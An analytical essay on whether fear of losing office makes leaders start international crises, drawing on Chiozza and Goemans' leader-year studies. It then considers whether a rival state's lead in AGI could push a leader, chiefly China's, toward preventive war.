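To learn whether fear of losing office makes leaders more warlike, researchers must count the years when threatened leaders kept the peace as well as the years when they attacked. Chiozza and Goemans did this for leaders from 1919 to 2003 in *Leaders and International Conflict*. They estimate that a leader becomes moderately more likely to start an international crisis as his risk of forcible removal rises, and less likely as his risk of regular removal rises. Most leaders in serious danger still start no crisis in a given year.

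### The leaders and their crises

In *Peace through Insecurity*, a 2003 article, Chiozza and Goemans use data on leader-years, each covering one leader in one year of office. Most earlier studies used country-years, which can mislead when power changes hands. Chiozza and Goemans give the example of the United States in 1953, which has separate entries for Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower. Eisenhower decided to start a crisis with Guatemala that year, but a study using country-years could have matched the crisis to Truman's political troubles.

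In these data, a leader initiates a crisis when he threatens or uses force abroad. The 2011 book counts 342 initiations. The 2003 article's data end in 1992 and include 8,855 leader-years. The book covers a longer period, and so more leader-years, which means there were fewer than four initiations per hundred leader-years.

The book also records that about 7% of leaders removed by regular means were punished, compared with 80% of those removed by force. *Which Way Out?* (Goemans 2008) reported nearly the same gap, with about 8% of leaders suffering exile, prison or death after a regular exit and 80% after an irregular one. By the book's figures, a prime minister with a 30% chance of losing the next election has about a 2% chance of losing and being punished, while a dictator with a 30% chance of falling to a coup has a 24% chance of falling and being punished.

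### Estimating a leader's danger

Nobody recorded how likely each leader was to fall. A president who lost power in a coup may have looked safe a week earlier, and one who survived may have been lucky. Chiozza and Goemans therefore estimated the risk from the country's political institutions and economy, whether it was fighting a civil war, and the leader's record in office. Insurers do much the same when they set a driver's premium from his age, car and past accidents, which help them estimate his risk of crashing even though they can't tell whether he will crash this year.

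Comparing these risks with the crises that leaders started would not be enough to show that insecurity leads to conflict, because conflict also affects a leader's hold on power. Suppose a president threatens a neighbour in March and his officers overthrow him in June. Insecurity and conflict would appear together whether he made the threat because he expected a coup or the officers acted because they thought the threat was reckless.

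Chiozza and Goemans dealt with this in their 2004 article on the targets of crises. They first use background facts alone to predict, for each leader in each year, the chance that he loses office and the chance that he becomes involved in a crisis. Then they use the predicted risk of losing office, rather than whether he actually lost it, to explain crises. In the same way, they use the predicted risk of a crisis to explain the loss of office. The president's threat in March cannot have raised his predicted risk of a coup, because the prediction took no account of the threat.

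The method works only if some background fact affects a leader's survival in office without directly affecting conflict. The 2004 article used two such facts, the leader's age and how long leaders of his country usually last. If two otherwise similar leaders differ in age, and the one whose age makes him more likely to lose office is attacked less often, researchers using this method attribute the difference to his insecurity. That is reasonable in a study of which leaders other states attack, but it would be harder to defend in a study of which leaders start crises, since a leader's age could directly affect his willingness to fight.

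The 2011 book also allows for the possibility that conflict and insecurity affect each other, but separates the risks of forcible and regular removal.

### How much the risk of removal matters

An average leader of a mixed regime has an 8.1% chance of starting a crisis in a given year when his risk of forcible removal is one in ten, and a 13.6% chance when it is three in ten. For autocrats, the chance rises only from 6.88% to 9.11% between low and high observed risk of forcible removal. A higher risk of regular removal lowers the chance of starting a crisis, as the theory predicts.

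These percentages are for hypothetical leaders with average characteristics and are well above the raw rate for all leaders, so the changes are more informative than the levels. The two increases are hard to compare because one is for a fixed change in risk and the other is for the range of risk that Chiozza and Goemans observed among autocrats. They may differ because autocrats react less to danger, or because the observed range was different from the fixed change.

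Even if the estimates are right about cause and effect, it is hard to blame any particular crisis on a leader's insecurity. A mixed-regime leader at the higher risk would still have had an 8.1% chance of starting a crisis if he had been at the lower risk. So about six in ten of the crises started by these leaders would have been expected anyway. For autocrats the share is about three-quarters. A historian who shows that a ruler feared a coup and then attacked a neighbour has therefore not shown that the ruler would have kept the peace if he had felt safe. This is a reason for caution about the individual cases, in addition to the selection problem.

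The leaders in these figures are also far from certain to lose power. A leader with a 30% risk of forcible removal will probably survive the year, so he could still lose a great deal if defeated. In the simple gamble described earlier, a leader has a 90% chance of keeping office after victory and a 10% chance after defeat. If he has a 70% chance in peace, he would need more than a 75% chance of winning for conflict to improve his chances. The rise in crises could therefore come from leaders who become willing to start conflicts they are likely to win, so it is poor evidence that leaders often accept bad odds because they are nearly certain to fall.

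Fighting for survival could produce the same rise even if leaders weren't gambling on victory. Goemans gives Amin's attack on Tanzania as an example. Tanzanian forces found the bodies of 120 Ugandan soldiers in a part of the occupied area where there had been no battle, and their commanders concluded that the men were executed mutineers. But Goemans also lists the Falklands War among conflicts that leaders started to forestall a coup, which fits badly with a decision the junta made just after Galtieri took office. A statistical link between coup risk and crises can't show which of these motives leaders had.

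### What conflict did for leaders' survival

In the 2003 article, Chiozza and Goemans set out two conditions that must hold if leaders gamble for survival by starting conflicts. Leaders at greater risk of losing power must start more conflicts, and victory must make them significantly safer than peace would. Showing that winners stay in power longer than losers is not enough to meet the second condition.

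Earlier research had been fairly encouraging about leaders' chances of keeping office after a conflict. Bueno de Mesquita and Siverson, whose 1995 study the article reviews, examined 191 cases of states at war between 1823 and 1974. Leaders who won stayed in office longer, and leaders whose armies suffered many deaths left sooner. In 2001 Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues followed 588 leaders from 35 countries in Europe and North America. Those who took part in international disputes tended to survive longer, whether or not they were democrats. After full-scale wars, the risk of removal fell greatly for democratic leaders. It rose for other leaders, but that rise was too uncertain to count as a finding.

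This evidence has two problems. The 2001 study apparently compared victories with defeats and draws combined, so it may have shown only that winning is better than failing to win. The second problem is that leaders choose their wars. A president who fights only when he is popular and expects to win will often stay in office afterwards, but that may be because of his popularity rather than the war.

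Goemans reports that another 2004 study he wrote with Chiozza found that victory did not significantly lengthen a leader's tenure, which counted against the gambling theory. He then analyzed the ways of losing office separately and found that conflict barely affects the risk of regular removal but significantly affects the risk of irregular removal. He concluded that the logic of diversionary war holds only for leaders who fear irregular removal.

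Elections are part of the reason victory does so little to protect leaders who face removal by regular means. Winston Churchill lost an election in 1945, Bülent Ecevit lost power after the Cyprus invasion, and George H. W. Bush lost the presidency after driving Saddam out of Kuwait. Voters were judging them on other things, particularly the economy. According to Goemans, victory protects leaders better against coups, because plotters find it harder to persuade soldiers to overthrow a successful leader and a successful army has less to complain about.

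Defeat, by contrast, can give officers reasons to stage a coup. Those who performed badly may expect a reorganization that ends their careers, and a coup lets them prevent it. They may also want to stop a peace treaty that would shrink the army. Goemans therefore expected leaders who lost wars either to be removed by force or to stay in power. Galtieri fits this expectation well.

The 2011 book studies these effects with a competing-risks model, which follows each leader from his first day in office and estimates the risks of regular and forcible exit separately. When estimating the risk of a coup, the model treats a president who loses an election in May as having avoided a coup until then. It distinguishes leaders who started a conflict from those who were attacked or inherited one, and it has separate variables for victory, defeat and draw in crises and in wars. Many crises end in a draw,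 and the model allows a draw to affect a leader differently from a defeat.

The model assumes that the two ways of losing office are independent. That is questionable, since a leader who hears of a plot may retire while he still can, and his departure then counts as regular even though he left because of the coup risk. Chiozza and Goemans checked the assumption with two kinds of test, and the first mostly supported it. They write that the second rejected it in only a handful of cases, but their online appendix shows 25 rejections in 64 tests, including every test for democracies and for rich countries. Statisticians regard both kinds of test as erratic, and few leaders of rich democracies fall by force, so the tests had few such cases to use. Even so, the estimates are better supported for poorer countries and for autocracies and mixed regimes than for rich democracies.

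### Why earlier tests of diversionary war disagreed

The evidence that leaders in trouble start conflicts is unusually weak for such a plausible idea. Patrick James complained in 1987 that "seldom has so much common sense in theory found so little support in practice." In studies that Goemans cites, Morgan and Anderson found that British governments behaved more aggressively abroad when support for the prime minister's party was low, but Meernik and Waterman found no significant link between American presidents' popularity and their use of force.

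In *Peace through Insecurity* (2003), Chiozza and Goemans even found the opposite of what the theory predicts. Insecure leaders started fewer crises than secure ones. A higher risk of a crisis also made leaders more likely to lose office, although under the theory a rally round the flag should have made them safer. The article measured the overall risk of losing office and did not distinguish between the ways a leader could lose it.

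The distinction between regular and forcible removal can reconcile that result with the later one. Suppose, with invented numbers, that secure leaders start a crisis in 8% of years, leaders who may lose an election in 5%, and leaders who may fall to a coup in 14%. A researcher collects 1,000 leader-years from insecure leaders. If 800 of them involve elections and 200 involve coups, they contain 40 + 28 = 68 crises, a rate of 6.8%, and insecurity seems to make leaders less likely to start a crisis. If 300 involve elections and 700 involve coups, they contain 15 + 98 = 113 crises, a rate of 11.3%, and insecurity seems to make leaders more likely to start one. Both counts are correct, but each rate depends on the mix of elections and coups in the sample, so neither is a good estimate of how often either kind of insecure leader starts a crisis.

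Studies of elected leaders support part of this explanation. Gaubatz found that democracies are more likely to enter wars early in the electoral cycle, when their leaders have least to fear from voters. Ostrom and Job argued that American presidents are more willing to use force when they are popular enough to survive a failure. Morgan and Anderson's British result conflicts with this pattern, so insecure elected leaders tend to avoid force, but with clear exceptions.

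Some researchers treated a bad economy as a sign that a leader was insecure, but the 2003 article found that economic growth affects conflict in two opposite ways. Growth makes a leader safer, and safer leaders in those data started more crises. Among equally safe leaders, however, growth made a crisis less likely. A recession could therefore raise or lower the number of crises, depending on which effect was larger. A study that compared recessions with conflicts without estimating leaders' risk of losing power could easily find a weak link in one period and none in another.

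### Whether rivals leave insecure leaders alone

Foreign governments can also see that a leader is in trouble, which might prevent some conflicts that would otherwise appear in the records. In the 2004 article, Chiozza and Goemans argue that a leader who would benefit at home from a conflict can demand better terms from his rivals, because he minds fighting less than they do. Attacking him is then less rewarding and more likely to end in war, so his rivals should avoid giving him an opportunity to start a conflict.

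The data fit the prediction that other states become less likely to target a leader in a crisis as his risk of losing office rises. Leeds and Davis had found something similar in 18 democracies between 1952 and 1988, where rivals more often held back when a government's domestic problems might make it respond aggressively. Saddam's attack on revolutionary Iran in 1980 was an exception.

According to this explanation, rivals avoid attacking an insecure leader because an attack would rally his people behind him. But Chiozza and Goemans found that the risk of being targeted had no discernible effect on a leader's chances of keeping office, and they acknowledge this gap by calling their support for the explanation qualified. Rivals may still hold back because they believe an attack would rally his people. They may also have other reasons, such as expecting the leader to fall soon and preferring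 to deal with his successor.

Gelpi and Grieco argued instead that challengers target inexperienced leaders because such leaders are likely to give way. They found that the longer a leader had been in office, the less often other states targeted his country. New leaders can be insecure as well as inexperienced, so the two arguments sometimes make opposite predictions about the same leader. Smith had suggested that the chance of being targeted might move in one direction and then reverse as insecurity increases. Chiozza and Goemans's method could not test for such a reversal.

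Rivals' avoidance cannot fully hide diversionary war. If they refuse to provoke a frightened leader, he has no convenient crisis to exploit, but he can still start one. They can prevent that only by making concessions or by persuading him that he would lose.

### Types of government and types of dictator

The consequences of losing office affect what a leader will accept in a negotiation, as well as whether he will gamble on war. In the formal model that Debs and Goemans (2010) present in *Regime Type, the Fate of Leaders, and War*, a leader will concede more to reach a peaceful settlement when his hold on office depends less on the outcome of the dispute and when the consequences of losing office are milder.

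Suppose that giving up a disputed province would raise a leader's chance of losing office by 20 percentage points, and that he values office at 1. If he could retire safely, which he values at 0.6, the concession lowers his expected payoff by 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.08. If he would go to prison, which he values at 0, the loss is 0.2. A leader who faces prison therefore needs a much better deal before he signs, even though the concession adds the same risk of losing office. If his rival is in the same position, there may be no terms that both can accept.

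Debs and Goemans report that their theory successfully predicts which kinds of non-democratic government become involved in war. They also use it to explain why democracies rarely fight each other. A democratic leader's tenure depends relatively little on how a war turns out, and he usually fares well after leaving office, so two such leaders can both compromise at little personal risk. This explanation improves on the one in the 2003 article, which attributed the peacefulness of democracies to their leaders' insecurity. Insecurity alone could not explain it if fear of a coup leads dictators to start more crises.

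Jessica Weeks's *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) classifies dictatorships by whether the leader's colleagues can hold him to account and whether those colleagues are mainly civilians or officers. She found that civilian dictatorships with powerful elites, such as the Soviet Union after Stalin, started no more conflicts overall than democracies did. Military juntas were more belligerent, which Weeks attributes to officers' greater readiness to see force as necessary and useful. Dictatorships under one dominant man were also more belligerent, because nobody could restrain or remove him and the people who reach such a position tend to be unusually willing to use violence.

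Weeks argues that leaders are more careful about war when powerful colleagues can remove them, while Chiozza and Goemans argue that the danger of forcible removal makes leaders more aggressive. Both can be true, because leaders differ in what they can do about the danger. A party leader whose colleagues will dismiss him only if he blunders can protect himself by avoiding reckless wars, but caution won't protect a ruler whose officers are already plotting against him. The manner of removal may also differ. When Nikita Khrushchev's colleagues deposed him in 1964, for example, he retired on a pension.

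Weeks's results also suggest a reason for the small effect among autocrats in the 2011 book. The book groups collective party leaderships with one-man dictatorships, so its estimate may average a strong reaction to the risk of removal with a weak one. This is a guess, because Weeks's study compares types of regime and does not estimate each leader's risk of removal.

### How far the estimates can be trusted

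The largest weakness is that nobody observed what leaders feared. Two presidents with similar institutions and growth rates, both facing civil wars, receive similar estimated risks of losing power, even if one has a loyal army and the other has just discovered a plot. A ruler may also misjudge his own position. No statistical model would have predicted Saddam's belief in a foreign conspiracy from Iraq's economy in 1990. If the differences between estimated risk and what leaders feared are random, they probably make the measured effect smaller than the real one. The measured effect could also be too large, because a civil war, for instance, both endangers a leader and gives him reasons to quarrel with neighbours who shelter his enemies.

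Missing records are a related difficulty, since governments in turmoil are often slow to publish economic figures. In the 2003 article, such gaps reduced the usable leader-years from 8,855 to 7,776. For the competing-risks model in the book, Chiozza and Goemans statistically estimated the missing economic data. They did this five times and combined the results so that the findings reflected the uncertainty about the missing values. This is better than discarding the incomplete years, but the economic figures for some of the most endangered leaders are still estimates.

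The leader-year data also omit most of what matters about the opponent. The 2003 article acknowledges that they can't measure the military balance between two countries, their trade with each other or whether they share a border. So the data can't show whether a leader attacked because he feared a coup or because a particular rival was growing stronger. For July 1914, such data would record how secure each government was and that a crisis began, but not how much ministers feared Russia.

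Starting a crisis is also a much smaller step than starting a war. A ruler who threatens a neighbour and withdraws the threat a week later would count in the data as having initiated a crisis, but he takes far less risk than Galtieri did in landing troops on the Falklands. Threatened leaders might start many such minor crises while being no more willing than others to begin a major war, or even less willing. The rise from 8.1% to 13.6% therefore doesn't show how likely a threatened leader is to go to war.

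The studies also confirm one another less than their number suggests, because Goemans wrote or co-wrote nearly all of them and they cover much the same leaders and crises. The difference between the 2003 and 2011 results shows how much the answer depends on how researchers define insecurity. Goemans had a theoretical reason for dividing removals into two kinds, and the very different fates of the two groups of leaders support the division. But he made it after the simpler version of the theory had failed, so other researchers need to test the new result with other data.

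*The Relationships between Political Survival and Crisis Initiation* offers a partial check, using data from 1919 to 2001. It also allows for effects in both directions, and it adds a measure of how hawkish each leader was. Hawks were more likely than doves to start a crisis, but the difference shrank as the likelihood of removal rose. This might be because the risk of removal pushes doves towards conflict, which would agree with the 2011 book, or because it makes hawks more careful, as the 2003 article would suggest. The study also argues that audiences prefer hawks when they face a foreign threat, so a dove is more likely than a hawk to lose power when a crisis is likely. A crisis might therefore help some endangered leaders stay in power and cause others to lose it, and an average for all leaders would hide this difference.

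There is also little evidence about great powers. Only a handful of states counted as great powers between 1919 and 2003, and few of their leaders faced a serious risk of a coup. Researchers can include great-power status in a model, as Chiozza and Goemans did in their study of targets, but this only accounts for a difference in the average rate of conflict. It does not test whether leaders of great powers respond to danger in the same way as leaders of small states. The book's historical chapters do not help either, because they cover Central American rulers between 1848 and 1918, who fought their neighbours with small armies and often helped to overthrow one another.

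## What the cases share, and whether a rival's AGI would repeat it

The simplest account of a desperate gamble has five conditions: a ruler expects ruin if he does nothing, he expects it soon, he thinks a war could remove the danger, he would lose little in defeat that he was not already going to lose, and he expects the fighting to be short or limited. None of the governments that started wars in 1914, 1980, 1982, 1990 and 2022 clearly met all five. A leader who saw a rival state approach AGI might fear ruin more than most of them did, but he would find it much harder to see how a war could help.

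| Case | In danger | Expected ruin in peace | Expected it soon | Thought war could remove the danger | Little more to lose in defeat | Expected a short or limited war |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Austria-Hungary, 1914 | State and dynasty | Partly: feared losing its southern provinces | Within years | Yes | No | Hoped for one, but accepted the risk of fighting Russia |
| Germany, 1914 | State's security | Partly: feared Russia's growth | Within years | Yes | No | Hoped Britain would stay out |
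| Germany, January 1917 (already at war) | Regime | Yes | Within months | Hoped so | Nearly | Yes |
| Iraq, 1980 | Regime | Partly | Unclear | Yes | No | Yes |
| Argentina, 1982 | Officers' safety | No | No | Only indirectly | No | Yes |
| Iraq, 1990 | Regime | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful | Yes |
| Russia, 2022 | Disputed | Doubtful | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Soviet Union, 1945–49 (avoided war) | Regime and state | Partly | Unclear | No | No | No |
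| United States, 1949–50 (rejected preventive war) | State's security | Partly | Within years | Doubtful | No | No |
| China, 1959–60 (bargained with neighbours) | Control of Tibet | Partly | Yes | No, a neighbour's help was worth more | No | Did not arise |
| Soviet Union, 1989–91 (attacked no other state) | Regime, then state | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |

These entries are judgements about what rulers believed, and they are least certain for Russia. Most of the governments that chose war thought it could remove the danger, and those that kept the peace mostly thought it could not. This pattern is weak evidence by itself. There are only eleven cases, scholars picked them for being striking, and a government that wants a war tends to persuade itself that the war will work.

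### Expecting ruin in peacetime

Expecting ruin from peace was neither necessary nor sufficient for rulers to start a war in these cases. Saddam came closest to expecting it in 1990, because he believed in a foreign plot against him and was running out of money. Galtieri was in no immediate danger when he agreed to the Falklands invasion. The plotters who seized power in Moscow in August 1991 did expect ruin, but they promised to leave other countries alone and attacked none.

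A rival's AGI could give a ruler reason for such a fear in at least three ways. The rival might use it to develop weapons or cyberattacks he could not resist, then order him to give way. It might use AGI to turn his public or officials against him. Or the rival's economy might grow so fast that his people stopped supporting a government that had let them fall behind.

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) imagine that the United States develops powerful AI first and gains a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to get its way in every area of power indefinitely. The worst outcome, which they call "trampling", would be for the United States to use this advantage to threaten another country's survival. They are unsure whether such an advantage is possible, but they think a government that feared trampling enough might start a preventive war, even at the risk of nuclear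 escalation.

Fearon, who set out the commitment problem between states in 1995, doubts that AGI would let anyone conquer a state with nuclear weapons. He argues this in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. The attacker would have to destroy almost all of the state's nuclear weapons at once, or stop almost all of them from reaching their targets. To destroy them, it would have to find and hit submarines, mobile launchers and hidden stores. Thousands of steps would have to go right in an operation that nobody could test beforehand, and the defender could add decoys cheaply. If the attacker built a near-perfect missile defence instead, the defender could smuggle bombs into the attacker's cities or hide them on the seabed.

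Fearon's example is North Korea, which has 7% of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, but whose nuclear bombs protect the Kim family from invasion. American superiority has not forced it to give up its weapons programme. Fearon argues that the result of a serious crisis between nuclear states depends a great deal on which side will run the greater risk of nuclear war, and that a ruler fighting for his life may care more than his opponent does.

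This is a strong argument against the idea that AGI would simply cancel nuclear deterrence, but it is less reassuring for a ruler who already feels threatened. Fearon admits that he doesn't know what a state could do if a rival's AGI could brainwash or blackmail the state's leaders. His argument also doesn't apply to rulers without nuclear weapons, who would have the most reason to fear trampling and the least ability to prevent it by force.

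Nuclear weapons would not protect a regime against subversion, which Saddam feared from Iran and Putin perhaps feared from Ukraine. A rival with AGI could write different propaganda for every reader and search for officials it could blackmail. Fearon thinks it fanciful that AGI could make large majorities believe whatever its owner wanted. He expects it to increase distrust and division instead, as social media already have in democracies. That may be less dangerous to a dictator than it sounds, since people who distrust one another will struggle to organise a revolt. A regime somewhat behind its rival would also have powerful AI for censorship and surveillance.

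The economic route would probably be slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two economies start out equal and AGI lets one grow by 20% a year while the other grows by 4%. After ten years the first is more than four times as large. Fearon argues that this lead would not help it conquer a nuclear-armed rival, but the Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons and still fell when it could no longer pay for grain. The comparison is limited because the slower economy in the example also grows by 48% over the ten years, so its citizens might envy their neighbours but would not be short of food.

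### What a leader would believe

Whether a leader thinks AGI could do these things matters more for the outbreak of war than whether it actually could. Karl Mueller, who has studied preventive war for RAND, argues in the collection by Kreps and colleagues that leaders' beliefs about AGI will matter more for stability than how quickly it arrives or what it can do. The foreign conspiracy Saddam feared was mostly imaginary, but he still invaded Kuwait. Conversely, a ruler who thinks AGI is just a fashionable phrase will not start a war over it, even if the danger is real.

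A ruler would need to hold several beliefs to fear trampling, and doubting any of them would make peace look safer. Patell and Guest list three: that a decisive advantage is technically possible, that the United States is on course to get one, and that it would want to use it to trample him. He would also have to think the advantage would last, because a temporary one might pass before anyone used it against him.

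China is the state most likely to be in this position, since the United States leads in AI and China is its main competitor. The best official evidence of its leaders' views is the 15th Five-Year Plan, adopted by the legislature in March 2026, which guides budgets and officials' priorities until 2030. The plan has only a short clause on AGI, about "exploring pathways towards AGI development". *AI Safety in the 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), a commentary on the plan, considers this wording deliberately cautious and finds no sign of a near-term timeline. Trivium China's *What China's 15th Five-Year Plan says about AGI, chips, and self-reliance* suggests that the government is not convinced that current methods are the only route to more general AI, or is reluctant to base national strategy on a disputed concept.

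The clause may not even refer to what Americans mean by AGI. The Chinese term, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, which need not match people at most tasks. *China declares AGI development to be a part of 5-year plan*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong, presents the clause as a commitment to AGI. But commenters point out that the same phrase has appeared in Chinese AI plans since 2017.

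Much more of the plan is about using AI in factories, laboratories and public services. According to the German Marshall Fund's *China's Next Technology Push*, the government is treating AI as a general-purpose technology to spread through the economy, rather than focusing only on frontier research. The plan also gives priority to "intelligentised" warfare, according to the defence publisher Janes. China's leaders clearly expect AI to affect the balance of power, but that does not mean they expect one country's breakthrough to settle it.

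Xi Jinping, China's president, has spoken about AI in similar terms. He called it an "epoch-making technological transformation" at his first formal meeting with ministers in 2026, according to TechRadar's *Xi Jinping pushes China's AI ambition but warns against idle capacity* (2026). In July he told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control, and objected to countries putting their own security above that of others, according to Xinhua's *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance* (2026). He compared AI to the steam engine and electricity in the same speech. The Nation Thailand's *Xi unveils four-pillar global AI governance plan with training and technology support* (2026) reports that he also warned of a new historical inequality if a few countries held most of the computing power.

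None of these statements describes an American AGI as a threat to the Communist Party's survival. Xi would be very unlikely to admit such a fear in public, so his speeches are weaker evidence than the plan, which directs money and careers. If the government had expected a rival to gain a decisive advantage within a few years, it would have had good reason to say more about AGI in the plan, though it could have kept its most urgent work secret.

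Some signs of fear also appear. In *Red Lines*, Remler (2026) reports that Chinese military commentators argued in 2023 that Western AI systems carry Western political values and could subtly influence their users. He connects this to a 2013 party directive against ideas such as "universal values" and Western constitutional democracy. Remler argues for treating Chinese AI as a threat to the United States, and a few commentators do not speak for the leadership. But the worry fits a party that has long treated foreign ideas as a danger to its rule. Patell and Guest cite research showing that Chinese military researchers saw AlphaGo, a Go-playing system built by the private company DeepMind, as part of American state power. If officials still think this way, they may take a breakthrough at an American company for a government project.

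China's response to American chip restrictions is one example of how its leaders behave when a rival tries to hold back their AI. On 16 November 2026 the US Commerce Department restricted remote access to certain advanced chips and servers. Three days later Xi received President Donald Trump in Shenzhen with unusual warmth. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* describes the welcome as an attempt to keep the dispute from getting worse, and says China's commerce ministry had threatened countermeasures if the two sides could not settle it. This is ordinary bargaining between governments that expect to keep trading. It suggests Chinese leaders did not yet see their position as desperate, although losing access to some chips is a much smaller danger than trampling.

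These views could change quickly, as the Iraqi leaders' view of the United States did in 1989. At the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen, Trump called the United States "the world leader in superintelligence" and said he would not let anyone control or stifle it (The Daily Jagran, *Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, 2026). A listener in Beijing might dismiss this as a boast, since Trump uses "superintelligence" to mean AI in general, but might take it more seriously after an American system had done something no Chinese system could.

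### Whether the danger seems near

Berchtold and the German generals in 1914, and probably Saddam in 1990, thought they had to act soon. But Galtieri had no deadline when he agreed to the invasion, and most of Putin's supposed motives had existed for years. A deadline therefore helps explain the timing of only some of these wars.

Experts disagree about how near AGI is. In the 2025 collection by Kreps and colleagues, Miles Brundage expected AI to be capable of most economically valuable computer work by 2027. Mueller did not expect AGI before the 2030s, and thought that economies and armed forces would then need more than a few years to adopt it widely. Fearon also stresses the delay between an idea and its use, because people still have to build factories, train soldiers and settle many arguments inside the government. A leader who accepted this would expect to have time to respond after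 a rival reached AGI, but a leader who thought AGI would design its own successors within weeks would not.

A leader's willingness to risk war also depends on whether he expects to catch up. Stalin could wait during the American atomic monopoly because he expected the danger to shrink, while Moltke in 1914 expected the danger to Germany to grow. China could be in either position. Remler reports that in February 2026 the Chinese company Zhipu released a system that scored just behind leading American ones on popular coding tests. A government that thinks it is a few months behind can be patient. But Patell and Guest point out that a small lead could grow much larger if AI speeds up AI research.

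Chip restrictions could therefore unintentionally move Chinese leaders from Stalin's position towards Moltke's, by persuading them that China will never catch up. Nobody knows how large this effect would be. A government that trusts its own chip industry may respond by spending more, and MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026) reports that many researchers noticed a confident tone in the Five-Year Plan.

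Outsiders may also misjudge when a rival will build AGI, as American intelligence misjudged when the Soviets would build their first atomic bomb. Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty before AGI would be the most dangerous time, because governments would not know what their rivals wanted or could do. She thinks a faster and more open race might be safer. Brundage, by contrast, argues that a faster race leads companies and governments to neglect safety and security. Another objection to Kreps's argument is that a faster race would give a frightened ruler less time to find out whether his fear was justified.

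### Whether a war could remove the danger

This condition best distinguishes the wars from the cases of restraint. Berchtold and Saddam thought victory would remove the source of their trouble. The source of the Soviet leaders' trouble in 1991 was inside their own country, and Stalin could not reach the factories that made American bombs. Argentina fits less well, because taking the islands could bring the officers prestige but could not remove the reasons civilians might put them on trial.

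A Chinese leader who feared an American AGI would have Stalin's problem in a milder form. China has missiles that could reach the United States, and hackers and spies who could reach American companies. But he could not occupy the country, and the knowledge of how to build advanced AI would survive in many places. Some strategists have proposed sabotage or strikes on data centres to stop such a project. Even if these delayed it, he would benefit only from what he could do with the extra time, and the United States would have a much stronger reason to use its AGI against him once it had one.

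Patell and Guest's formal model shows how much depends on this. State A will gain a decisive advantage unless state B fights a preventive war now. War costs B an amount *c* and ends the danger. If B waits and A tramples it, B loses a larger amount, *V*. With *q* as the probability that A would trample it, B expects to lose *qV* by waiting, so it fights if

*qV* > *c*.

Suppose B would lose 100 if A trampled it and 40 if they went to war. B then fights if it thinks A is more than 40% likely to trample it.

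Now change one assumption, so that war stops A's project only with probability *s*. If it fails, B pays for the war and still faces the danger. B then fights only if

*sqV* > *c*.

With the same costs and a 60% chance of trampling, the war would need better than a two-in-three chance of stopping A to be worth fighting. If B thinks trampling is only 40% likely, no war is worth fighting, even one certain to stop A. This calculation assumes that a failed attack would not make A any more hostile, an assumption that favors war.

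B might also have a better option than war. Mueller thinks Chinese leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, copy what they could through espionage and then use it more effectively. A war would make this strategy much harder, because American companies would guard their work more closely and China would lose what access it still had to foreign chips. Chinese leaders might also doubt that the US government could control an AGI built by a private company.

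### How much defeat would add

Truncated punishment has the least support in these cases of any part of the theory. It fits neither Austria-Hungary in 1914 nor Galtieri when he agreed to the invasion. The closest matches are rulers who were already at war: Germany's commanders in January 1917, Saddam when he refused to leave Kuwait, and Galtieri after the landing. If this pattern holds more widely, desperation better explains why leaders keep fighting than why they start.

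A leader who was certain of being trampled would be an exception, because he would be desperate in peacetime. How certain he would have to be follows from the simple gamble, with its 90% chance of keeping power after a victory and 10% after a defeat. Say that he sees a 50% chance that a decisive advantage is possible, a 50% chance that his rival would get it first and a 40% chance that the rival would use it to destroy him. The risk is then

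0.5 × 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.1.

If he faces no other danger, he has a 90% chance of surviving in peace, and even certain victory would gain him nothing. If he puts each chance at 90%, the risk rises to 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%, and he should accept any war he has more than about a one-in-five chance of winning. Moderate doubts on each point make war a bad bet, but a small circle of advisers who shared the same convictions could quickly remove those doubts.

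A nuclear war could kill a large part of a country's population, whereas a rival with AGI might overthrow the government but leave most people alive, and perhaps richer. The agency problem could therefore be extreme, because a ruler who expected to die either way would lose little from a war in which his citizens lost almost everything. But his generals and officials would have to carry out the order, and many of them could hope to survive under a new government, as Soviet officials did after 1991.

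Exile might protect him less than it protected earlier rulers. Idi Amin could live in Saudi Arabia because Tanzania could not reach him there. A state with a decisive advantage could probably reach a former ruler anywhere, so his safety in exile would depend on that state's goodwill.

Nuclear weapons make trampling less likely, which makes peace more attractive. They also make defeat less dangerous for the ruler, as in Putin's case. That could encourage a small attack on an opponent that did not want to escalate, but it would not encourage a large one, because the United States could retaliate with its own nuclear weapons.

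### Expecting a short or limited war

Saddam, Putin and Argentina's junta all expected a short or limited war. Austria-Hungary is a partial exception, because its ministers accepted the risk of fighting Russia. Nearly all of these governments were wrong about how the war would develop. They usually misjudged what other people would do, such as Khomeini refusing to make peace, Thatcher sending a fleet and the Ukrainians fighting back.

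A leader could hardly expect a short war against the United States or China if it began with missiles, but might expect a short conflict if it began with sabotage or a cyberattack. Mueller notes that ways to attack a rival's AI range from open military strikes to sabotage so subtle that nobody can say who did it. A covert attack would look limited in advance and could go ahead without a public decision for war. The attacker would still be relying on the victim's restraint, much as the ministers in Vienna relied on the tsar's.

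AGI could also make leaders less confident in their military plans. Fearon points out that if cyberattacks improve, a government cannot be sure its own systems will work, which should make it more reluctant to begin any complex operation. The effect depends on both sides having the same fear. A leader who thought only his own systems were at risk might decide he had to act before they failed.

### Reassuring a rival that fears trampling

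If fear of trampling could lead to war, the state ahead in AI has an interest in reducing that fear. Patell and Guest ask how the United States could convince its rivals that it would not trample them even if it could. This is the commitment problem again, because a promise made before AGI may not hold afterwards. The gains from breaking it might be enormous, and the people who made it might have changed their minds or left office.

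In the model, the United States is either restrained or aggressive, and the rival cannot tell which. Making a sacrifice now to show good intentions does not help, because an aggressive government would gladly make the same sacrifice to avoid a war and dominate later. A penalty for breaking a promise not to dominate the rival can work, but only if it is at least as large as the gain from domination. The harm to the United States' reputation would probably be much smaller than that. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to a foreign adversary, and a state that could dominate the others would need their trust less.

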